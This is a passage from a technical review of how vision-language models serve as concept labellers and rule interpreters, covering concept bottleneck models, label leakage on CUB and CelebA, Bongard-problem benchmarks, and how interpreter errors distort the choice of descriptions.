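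The labellers were CLIP, Grounding DINO (the program that checks for objects in HalluScope) and LLaVA-Phi3, a small version of LLaVA. LLaVA answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. CLIP returned similarity scores, and the researchers used some expert labels to fit a cut-off for each concept. They did not do this for the other two labellers.

| Labeller | Shapes3D precision | Shapes3D recall | CelebA precision | CelebA recall | CUB precision | CUB recall |
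|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which means that a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

On Shapes3D, LLaVA did no better than guessing. Every picture fits five of the 42 concepts (one each for the floor, wall and object colours, the size and the shape), so a concept accepted at random would be right 12% of the time. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial scenes are too unlike the models' training images. The vocabulary may also be partly to blame, since a labeller has to tell a "slightly big object" from a "big object" without another picture for comparison. CLIP did better, but the researchers made its task easier by letting it choose the best match within each group of mutually exclusive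 concepts, such as the ten wall colours.

LLaVA-Phi3 answered "yes" too rarely on the bird images, contrary to what a general lean towards "yes" predicts. It was right in 92% of its acceptances but missed a third of the concepts that fit. About 20% of the concepts fit a given bird, so its yes-rate must have been around 14%. A model that always answered "yes", as the original LLaVA nearly did on POPE, would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 1.

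Some of these false rejections may come from the procedure. If LLaVA answered neither "yes" nor "no", the researchers prompted it once more. If the second reply was also unusable, they recorded the concept as absent, which can only lower recall.

### What the labeller knew about the birds

The labels themselves cause a bigger problem. As Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the standard 112-concept version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. If most photographs of a species show grey legs, "grey leg" counts as present even when the bird is sitting on its legs. If a labeller correctly answers "no" for that photograph, its answer is counted as a false rejection.

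Saralajew and colleagues compared the standard labels with the original ones, in which one person had judged each photograph. The two agreed in only about 82% of cases. They argue that a model which follows what each photograph shows should agree with the standard labels about that often, and that much higher agreement requires recognizing the species and predicting its typical features. (A very careful labeller might exceed 82% somewhat, because the original labels contain mistakes.)

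When a fifth of the concepts are present, the precision and recall of LLaVA imply agreement of roughly 92%, and those of Grounding DINO imply 97%. Both figures are suspiciously high for labellers that are meant to judge visual details such as wings and bellies.

In LLaVA's case, an obvious possible reason is that the prompt named the species before asking about the concept. According to the preprint by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), the prompt begins "This is an image of", followed by the correct class. If LLaVA's language model had learned from text that cardinals are red, it could answer "yes" to "red wing" without using the photograph. It could also have recognized the wing in the photograph, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

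Testing the same prompt with a blank image, or the same photograph without the prompt's first sentence, would show how much the name contributes. Debole and colleagues report neither test, so their study doesn't show whether the wording caused LLaVA's errors or its successes. A precision of 0.92 is probably too optimistic for an interpreter that has to judge an unfamiliar bird from a description alone.

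### Right classes from wrong concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained a CBM on each labeller's verdicts. They measured how well each CBM predicted the class (F1) and how well its concept scores matched the expert labels (concept AUC, averaged over all concepts). Of the three existing systems, LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO.

| Source of concept labels | CelebA class F1 | CelebA concept AUC | CelebA leakage | CUB class F1 | CUB concept AUC | CUB leakage |
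|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, the CBM with LLaVA's labels predicted gender as well as the one with expert labels (both had an F1 of 0.95), but its concept AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the CBM with expert labels. Comparing the models only by their gender predictions would miss this difference.

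The AUC of 0.51 is probably better than chance here, although it would normally mean chance. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same group, reports areas under the ROC curve of 0.62–0.68 on CelebA for the other three automatic systems, which have values of 0.32–0.41 in the table. The two papers evidently calculate the measure differently. The lower values may be areas under a precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives only the share of concepts that are present, about 0.22 on CelebA. Either way, there is a real gap between LLaVA's labels and the experts'.

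The usual explanation for good predictions from poor concepts is leakage, where a concept's score contains information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. In an example from Debole and colleagues, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team visible in the picture, which helps the model predict "male". Each such score may contain very little information about the class, but the linear layer can combine the information from 39 of them.

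A high F1 isn't proof of leakage, because some concepts, such as "goatee", legitimately help to predict gender. Debole and colleagues therefore measure leakage against what the expert labels allow:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their expert labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the class from the expert labels of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the CBM's scores for the same concepts.
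3. Subtract the first F1 from the second, and count a negative difference as zero.
4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, average the differences, and divide by the largest average that was possible.

Suppose there are two concepts, and the expert labels give an F1 of 0.5 with the first concept alone and 0.7 with both, while the CBM's scores give 0.9 in each case. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The expert labels' F1 averages 0.6, so the average difference could be at most 0.4, and the leakage is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

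LLaVA's labels led to leakage of 0.99 on CelebA. The exact figure is puzzling, since it implies that linear classifiers reached an average F1 of at least 0.99 from subsets of the scores, whereas the complete CBM reached 0.95. Still, gender must have been easy to predict even from the concepts least related to it. The score for "wearing lipstick" also varied with arched eyebrows, a pointy nose, rosy cheeks and a necklace, as one would expect if it partly measured whether the person looked like a woman.

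The prompt may also have contributed to this. The class on CelebA is gender, so the same template gave LLaVA the person's gender before each question about a concept such as lipstick or a moustache. Any stereotype in its answers would then have entered the labels, and the extractor would have learned to detect gender in place of the 39 concepts. But the prompt can't be the only cause of leakage, because the CBM with expert labels had a value of 0.41.

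### Why the bird scores show so little leakage

The low leakage on CUB is less reassuring than it looks, because the measure can detect little leakage there. Each species has its own combination of standard labels, so the complete set of expert labels already identifies the species, and the CBM's scores can hardly do better.

Saralajew and colleagues avoided this problem by using the labels for individual photographs. A classifier given only those labels identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while common CBMs exceed 70%. Noise in the labels explains some of the gap, and a graded score can contain real visual detail that a yes-or-no label misses. But when they restricted the extractor to small patches of the photograph, the accuracy a classifier could reach from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the extra information evidently came from the bird or the scene as a whole.

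Small patches didn't guarantee that the extractor used the right part, either. With the standard labels, scores for concepts about the body, wings and tail often relied on the head. This mismatch also undermines interventions. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the linear layer has learned to use it as evidence about the species. A person who corrects the score after looking at the beak then changes the layer's evidence about the species.

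Leakage is possible even when concept names are meaningless. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) note that random concepts can give about the same class accuracy as the best CBMs of the time, much as random words did almost as well as GPT-3's descriptors with CLIP. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trace one cause to linearity. If both steps of a CBM are linear, they amount to a single linear step from image features to classes. With enough concepts, that step can be any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

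A language-bottleneck classifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single description has much less room for this, because each verdict carries at most one bit. Its interpreter can still misread the description, for example by accepting every woman as "a person wearing lipstick".

### Labels that come with a box

Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM to tie each label to a place in the image. Grounding DINO draws a box around each concept it finds, and the system discards weak matches. It can also train on cut-outs of the boxes to make the extractor depend less on the background. To limit leakage, the researchers compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts, roughly the number that contribute to each class. With five effective concepts, VLG-CBM's class accuracy was between 4.27 and 51.09 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods on five benchmarks.

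In Debole and colleagues' tests, the benefit for the concepts depended on the images. VLG-CBM had by far the best concept AUC of the automatic systems on CUB (0.79), but the worst on CelebA (0.32), where its leakage was 0.92. A detector can draw a box around a necktie, but it has no obvious place to draw one for "young", "attractive" or "blurry". A box is therefore a useful check for objects and parts, but a poor one for properties of a whole face or picture.

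### A few labels from people

Expert labels for a small share of the images can correct a model's verdicts. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. They first used CLIP to score 312 expert concepts for CUB. A linear layer on top of these scores classified the species correctly in 75.84% of cases, but concept accuracy was only 24.43%. Concept accuracy was also low on two easier animal datasets, at 58.85% and 49.02%.

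A cut-off that was too low could explain part of this, since most of the 312 concepts are absent from any given bird. But CLIP also ranked some concepts wrongly. It tended to assign the bird's main colour to other parts, so for a yellow bird it gave the highest scores to a yellow throat, upper tail, bill and under tail. This fits CLIP's near-chance results on captions that swap the attributes of two objects.

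Their remedy adds a trainable layer that adjusts CLIP's concept scores. One part of the loss pulls the scores towards the expert labels of nine photographs per species, about 30% of those available. A second part pushes photographs of the same species towards similar scores and photographs of different species towards different ones. Concept accuracy rose to 63.53% and species accuracy to 81.45%. Because the second part rewards the layer for recognizing the species, some of the gain in concept accuracy may come from that rather than from detecting the concepts in each photograph more accurately.

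*Concepts Worth Having* needs fewer expert labels. Its method, VH-CBM, works like this:

1. An image network, either CLIP's or DINOv3, turns every image into a vector.
2. Experts label the concepts in a small number of images, 340 in the main comparison.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process estimates the score of a new image from the labelled images. Those with similar vectors count most, and the estimate comes with a measure of its own uncertainty.
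4. A linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

The uncertainty also helps decide which concepts the experts should label next. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, no expert labels | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| LF-CBM, no expert labels | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
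| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3, 340 labelled images | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary CBM, all images labelled | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

VH-CBM beat all the automatic systems on every dataset, and on birds and skin lesions it matched or beat a CBM with complete expert labels. On CelebA, 340 images were too few for it to match the fully labelled CBM.

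The method takes only image vectors from the pretrained model, and examples labelled by experts define each concept. It never prompts the model to judge whether a description fits, so misleading wording can't bias the scores. However, someone has to label new examples for every new description, which makes the method unsuitable for a classifier that generates new descriptions as it runs.

The bird results need the same caution, because VH-CBM with DINOv3 had a species F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the CBM with complete expert labels. Its concept scores probably contain a good deal of information about the species beyond what the concepts' names suggest, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of this leakage.

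### Descriptions in the model's own words

A generative model can also describe an image before being asked about a particular concept. LangCBM, from *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026), trains a model to write about the visual concepts in an image. A small additional step extracts concept values from the text and predicts the class. The paper reports concept and class accuracy competitive with other CBMs, and high accuracy after people correct the concepts.

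With this design, the question doesn't suggest an answer, just as "How many flowers are there?" doesn't suggest a count. The model can still describe things that are likely to be in the image but aren't, and if the text doesn't mention a concept, it may be absent from the image or the model may have left it out. Because the model learns from example descriptions, its errors will also depend on who or what wrote those examples.

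### Newer models as judges

LLaVA-Phi3 was already a small model when Debole and colleagues tested it. They expected larger ones, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, to label better, but left the test to future work because of the cost. Newer systems use large models as labellers. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal model names concepts that an existing classifier has learned, then marks each as present or absent in grids of 25 images. The resulting CBMs predicted their concepts better than earlier CBMs did. But there seems to be no published concept-by-concept comparison of labels from the strongest models of 2026 with expert labels.

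The closest test is *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether models can judge a CBM's explanation as people do. For each of 300 images, people saw explanations from two CBMs at a time, each a list of up to five concepts, and chose the better one. This produced 2,700 judgements of 900 pairs. Five open models then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked how often the ratings ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

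The best single model, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed with people in 63.3% of cases, and the other four in 45.5–53.9%. Random rankings would agree in 50%. Two equal ratings counted as a failure, so the low figures don't mean that the models rated the worse explanations higher. Summing the five models' ratings raised agreement to 70.7%, while a vote across the models on each pair gave only 51.5%. Both methods used the same ratings, but a sum produces fewer ties and keeps the size of each difference, so the readout again mattered as much as the choice of model.

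People found the task hard too. All three annotators agreed on only 283 of the 900 pairs, and on pairs where they all agreed, the summed ratings matched them 83% of the time. The models had at most about nine billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The prompt for rating whole explanations also included the correct class, so a model could favour the explanation behind the correct prediction without checking whether its concepts fit the image.

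## Bongard problems: applying a rule that has been stated

A language-bottleneck classifier finds a description and then applies it, and Bongard problems test both steps on the same pictures. Mikhail Bongard published 100 of these puzzles in *Pattern Recognition* (1970). Each has six simple black-and-white drawings on the left that share a property and six on the right that lack it, and the solver has to put the difference into words. In problem 6, for example, the drawings on the left show triangles and those on the right show quadrangles.

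### Finding a rule and applying it

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave eight models all 100 problems in several forms:

- To test whether a model could find the rule, they showed it all twelve drawings and asked for one rule per side.
- In a brainstorming version, the model proposed 20 pairs of rules, and it succeeded if the right pair was among them.
- To test whether it could apply the rule, they showed it one drawing at a time, along with the correct rules for both sides in words, and asked which rule the drawing fitted.

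The last task tests only how well the model applies stated rules, because it no longer has to discover them. The model chooses between two rules instead of answering yes or no, so a tendency to say "yes" can't affect the result, although the model can still favour one of the two options.

The table shows how many of the 100 problems five of the models got right. In the first and third columns, a model generally had to succeed in two of three attempts for a problem to count as right.

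| Model | Found the rule | Had it among 20 proposals | Judged all 12 drawings correctly | Found the rule and judged all 12 correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44 | 72 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 52 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 53 | 24 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 46 | 30 | 11 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15 | 41 | 20 | 6 |

For comparison, 20 people recruited online found the rule in about 47 of 99 problems on average, and the best of them found it in 68. People can probably do better, since the same group averaged 20 on the first 49 problems, while five people in an earlier laboratory study averaged 42. The laboratory participants had to spend at least two minutes on a problem before skipping it. Wüst and colleagues didn't ask people to judge single drawings, so there is no human baseline for the interpreter's task.

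Judging all twelve drawings correctly is a strict test, since guessing would succeed once in 4,096 tries. GPT-4o's accuracy averages about 76% over the 100 problems, compared with 50% for guessing. An interpreter this accurate is useful but would still misjudge about three of the twelve drawings in a typical problem.

The ability to find a rule and the ability to apply a stated one overlap surprisingly little. The model o1 found 28 rules that it couldn't apply correctly to all twelve drawings. In problem 31, for example, the drawings on the left contain one line and those on the right contain two. o1 found this rule in two of three attempts, but misjudged three of the drawings when given the rule.

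Models could also apply a rule they had failed to find. In problem 8, the shapes are on the right side of the frame in one group and on the left side in the other. No model found this rule in any attempt or had it among its 20 proposals, although 18 of the 20 people found it. Once they had the rule, seven of the eight models placed every drawing correctly, and the eighth, Claude, was right 94% of the time.

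o1 found some rules that it couldn't apply, perhaps because it had learned them from its training data. The problems and their solutions have been public for decades. Wüst and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also suggest that models may guess a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it against each one. In either case, a model's correct description of a rule is weak evidence that the model will apply it correctly.

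### Two ways of being wrong about a drawing

The drawings in problem 16 show spirals that turn clockwise or anticlockwise from the centre. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL answered "clockwise" for all twelve drawings in all three attempts, which gave them 50% accuracy because half of the spirals turn clockwise.

In problem 55, a shape has a cavity in its outline and a small circle nearby. The question is whether the circle is to the left or right of the cavity when seen from inside the shape. Wüst and colleagues found that the models' answers were strongly correlated with the circle's position in the picture as a whole, which is irrelevant to the rule. For every drawing, five of the models gave the same answer in all three attempts, so a majority vote over attempts wouldn't have helped. They seem to have consistently applied a different rule from the one in the prompt.

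### Photographs and newer models

*Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,010 similar problems built from photographs. The concepts are short phrases such as "animals are running" or "a man without beard". The negative images match only part of the concept, for example animals standing still. The solver has to decide whether a new photograph belongs with the positive images.

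People were right in 91% of cases, the best learning algorithm in 64%, and GPT-4V, which received the images directly, in only 54%. Guessing would be right in 50%. To make the test harder, Wu and colleagues had used CLIP to choose new photographs that looked unlike the other members of their group, which puts methods with CLIP-like features at a particular disadvantage.

One of Wu and colleagues' systems was close to a language-bottleneck classifier. It extracted concepts from captions, revised them by questioning a generative multimodal model about the images, and accepted a new photograph if the model reported all the remaining concepts in it. Its accuracy was 55.5%. They report that it rarely found the true concept and often kept irrelevant ones, so its low score doesn't show how well the model would have applied the correct description.

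Later models did far better on these photographs. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, report 96% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 of the problems. Their version was easier because the models received two new images, one from each side, and had to decide which belonged to which side. It also didn't require a description, so a model could match the images by general resemblance.

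Małkiński and colleagues also showed models a whole problem with a proposed rule, either the true one or one from another problem, and asked whether the rule was correct. The open models' results suggest that some tend to agree with any rule and others tend to disagree.

To find out whether the unusual drawings were to blame for poor results on the classic problems, they rebuilt 60 of them with photographs. People found 65% of the rules, while the best model found 22%. Unfamiliar drawings therefore can't be the main difficulty. (*Bongard-RWR+* (2025) extends this collection to 5,400 problems based on 54 concepts.)

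*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) directly follows up the test of stated rules. The model receives the true rule and five labelled pairs of drawings, and has to classify the remaining pair. GPT-4o was right in 77.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 83.5%. GPT-4o's result is barely above the 76% it achieved without labelled drawings in the earlier study. The prompts differed, but the labelled examples evidently did little to make up for what GPT-4o missed in the drawings.

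Langenfeld and colleagues also tried replacing the model's judgement with a program. The model turns the rule into code that measures something in the drawing, such as how elongated a shape is, and an optimizer adjusts the cut-off to fit the labelled drawings. If no program classifies at least 90% of them correctly, the model judges the new drawings itself. This combination raised Claude's accuracy to 86.5% overall, and from 74.4% to 81.5% on spatial rules. The code also shows what the system checks, which a verdict from the model doesn't. But a program tuned to ten drawings may separate them by a measurement that only roughly matches the stated rule.

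*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tests the newest models, using computer-generated scenes and a program that can check every rule exactly. GPT-6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, picked the right rule from a list in 68.8% of the ordinary problems but stated it without a list in only 21.3%. On problems that combine two rules, it picked the right answer in 84.1% and stated it in 5.3%. The second gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since an answer that gives only one of the two rules presumably counts as wrong.

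Xu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, giving GPT-6-Sol a rule in words and asking for a program that draws scenes that follow it and scenes that break it. About 85% of the scenes were correct for ordinary rules and 83% for combinations. The model therefore understands most of the rules, and its difficulty in the first task more likely lies in seeing or comparing the pictures. Their main results don't include verdicts on single images with the rule given, and there seems to be no published figure for the strongest models of 2026 on this task.

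### Do worked examples or reasoning help?

Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning* using VALSE, a benchmark that pairs images with correct captions and slightly altered ones. The alterations involve features such as existence, number, spatial relations and actions. The models answered the question "Does the following sentence describe the image?", which is what an interpreter has to decide.

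Ten of the 14 models could also receive worked examples, each consisting of an image, a sentence and the correct answer. Dogan and colleagues either chose these at random or picked ones that resembled the new image and sentence. In a third version, the similar examples also included step-by-step reasoning generated by LLaVA-NeXT. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with four examples.

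| Model | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Similar examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-9B | 45.2 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 77.2 |
| Idefics2-8B | 72.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.1 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.2 |
| MMICL | 59.2 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 28.4 |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 17.2 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 |

OpenFlamingo-3B scored only 17.2% on questions with two possible answers because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no", and such replies counted as errors. Random examples taught it the format and brought its accuracy to about chance. The reasoning examples instead led OpenFlamingo-3B and MMICL to write out their reasoning but often leave out the final answer. Much of the table therefore reflects whether the models answered in the right form.

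Idefics2-8B followed the format from the start, so its results better show how examples and reasoning affect judgement. Examples alone barely changed its average accuracy, and reasoning raised it by about three points. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% on spatial relations but fell from 94.3% to 79.8% on whether something was present. Reasoning may help the model combine several observations, but a simple question about an object leaves little to combine, and reasoning gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The effects of reasoning on newer models, described earlier, were similarly mixed.

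Idefics-9B's larger gain from similar examples also calls for caution. Dogan and colleagues found that similarity between the sentences mattered slightly more than similarity between the images. A model could therefore improve its score by copying the answer attached to a similar sentence, without looking more closely at the picture.

### How wrong verdicts affect the choice of a description

Suppose a search chooses a description by how well it separates six positive and six negative images, as in a Bongard problem. The interpreter accepts an image that fits with probability a and one that doesn't fit with probability f, and its errors are independent. The correct description then separates all twelve images with probability

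P = a⁶ · (1 − f)⁶

To illustrate, we can use LLaVA-1.5's rates on POPE's questions about objects, where a was about 0.78, and f was about 0.12 for near misses and 0.03 for random negatives. Rates for other kinds of description may be quite different.

| Negative images | All six positives accepted | All six negatives rejected | All twelve correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0.225 | 0.464 | 0.10 |
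| Random | 0.225 | 0.833 | 0.19 |

A search that required perfect separation would therefore discard the correct description about nine times in ten when the negatives are near misses, and about four times in five when they are random. Most of this loss comes from false rejections, which are easy to overlook when the main concern is hallucinated objects.

Accepting any description with which the interpreter classifies at least ten of the twelve images correctly would keep the correct description in 67% of cases with near misses, but it would also let in more wrong ones. If the interpreter's verdicts on an irrelevant description are like coin tosses, about two in every 100 irrelevant descriptions would pass.

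The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic. If GPT-4o's errors on the 100 classic problems had been independent, its 76% accuracy would have given twelve correct verdicts in about 4 problems. It actually judged all twelve drawings correctly, in all three attempts, in 19 problems. Its errors were concentrated on certain rules, such as the one about spirals. The search will therefore usually keep a correct description of an easy kind but almost always reject one of a hard kind.

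### What a fitted cut-off can correct

If the interpreter returns a score, the search can choose the cut-off that best separates the examples. Some cut-off separates them perfectly whenever

lowest score of a positive image > highest score of a negative image

A constant bias towards "yes", such as a language prior can cause, adds the same amount to both sides and leaves this condition unchanged. Errors that depend on what is in the image can reverse it. The table gives invented scores for "a bird with a hooked bill", where a score above zero counts as "yes" by default.

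| Image | Fits? | Score with a constant lean | Score with a lean that depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Macaw | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Barn owl | yes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Stork | no | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tern | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pigeon on a falconer's glove | no | 0.5 | 3.2 |

With the default cut-off of zero, the interpreter accepts all six images in both columns. In the constant case, moving the cut-off to 2.25 corrects every error. In the other case, the glove suggests a bird of prey and raises the pigeon's score above the barn owl's, so any cut-off that rejects the pigeon also rejects the owl.

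Fitting the cut-off also makes a wrong description more likely to separate the images perfectly by chance. If an irrelevant description produces random scores for twelve images, the chance that the six positive images have the six highest scores is 1 in 924. This is more than four times the 1 in 4,096 chance of a perfect separation with a fixed cut-off and coin-toss verdicts, although it is still small for any one description.

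### When a wrong description wins

The correct description also has to score higher than its competitors. Suppose five of the six birds with hooked bills are sitting on bare branches and none of the other birds are. "A bird on a bare branch" is easy to judge, so we can assume that the interpreter makes no errors with it. This wrong description then gets eleven of the twelve images right. At the rates for near misses, the correct description scores lower than the wrong one in 63% of cases and ties with it in 26%. Even at the rates for random negatives, the correct description scores lower in 46% of cases.

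More examples help if the link between hooked bills and bare branches is a coincidence, because new photographs will break the pattern. But if most birds with hooked bills in the collection really do sit on bare branches, the correct description will settle at about 83% accuracy and the wrong one at about 92%, so a larger sample makes the wrong choice more certain. The classifier would make better predictions with the wrong description, but that description would mislead readers about what the positive examples have in common.

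Choosing among candidate rules can help despite such errors. Langenfeld and colleagues had a model propose twelve rules for each problem, then selected one with their combined method, which uses both code and the model's own judgement. This raised the number of solved problems from 24 to 31 for GPT-4o and from 44 to 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The search can also choose a description that the interpreter consistently misapplies, which is harder to detect. In every attempt at problem 55, for example, GPT-4o judged the circle to be left of the cavity in the same six drawings and right of it in the other six, and it was wrong about three drawings in each group. If someone sorted the drawings into these two groups, perhaps by the circle's position in the frame, "the circle is to the left of the cavity" would separate the examples perfectly with GPT-4o as the interpreter. The search could then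 choose that description, although it is false for half of the drawings that the classifier accepts.
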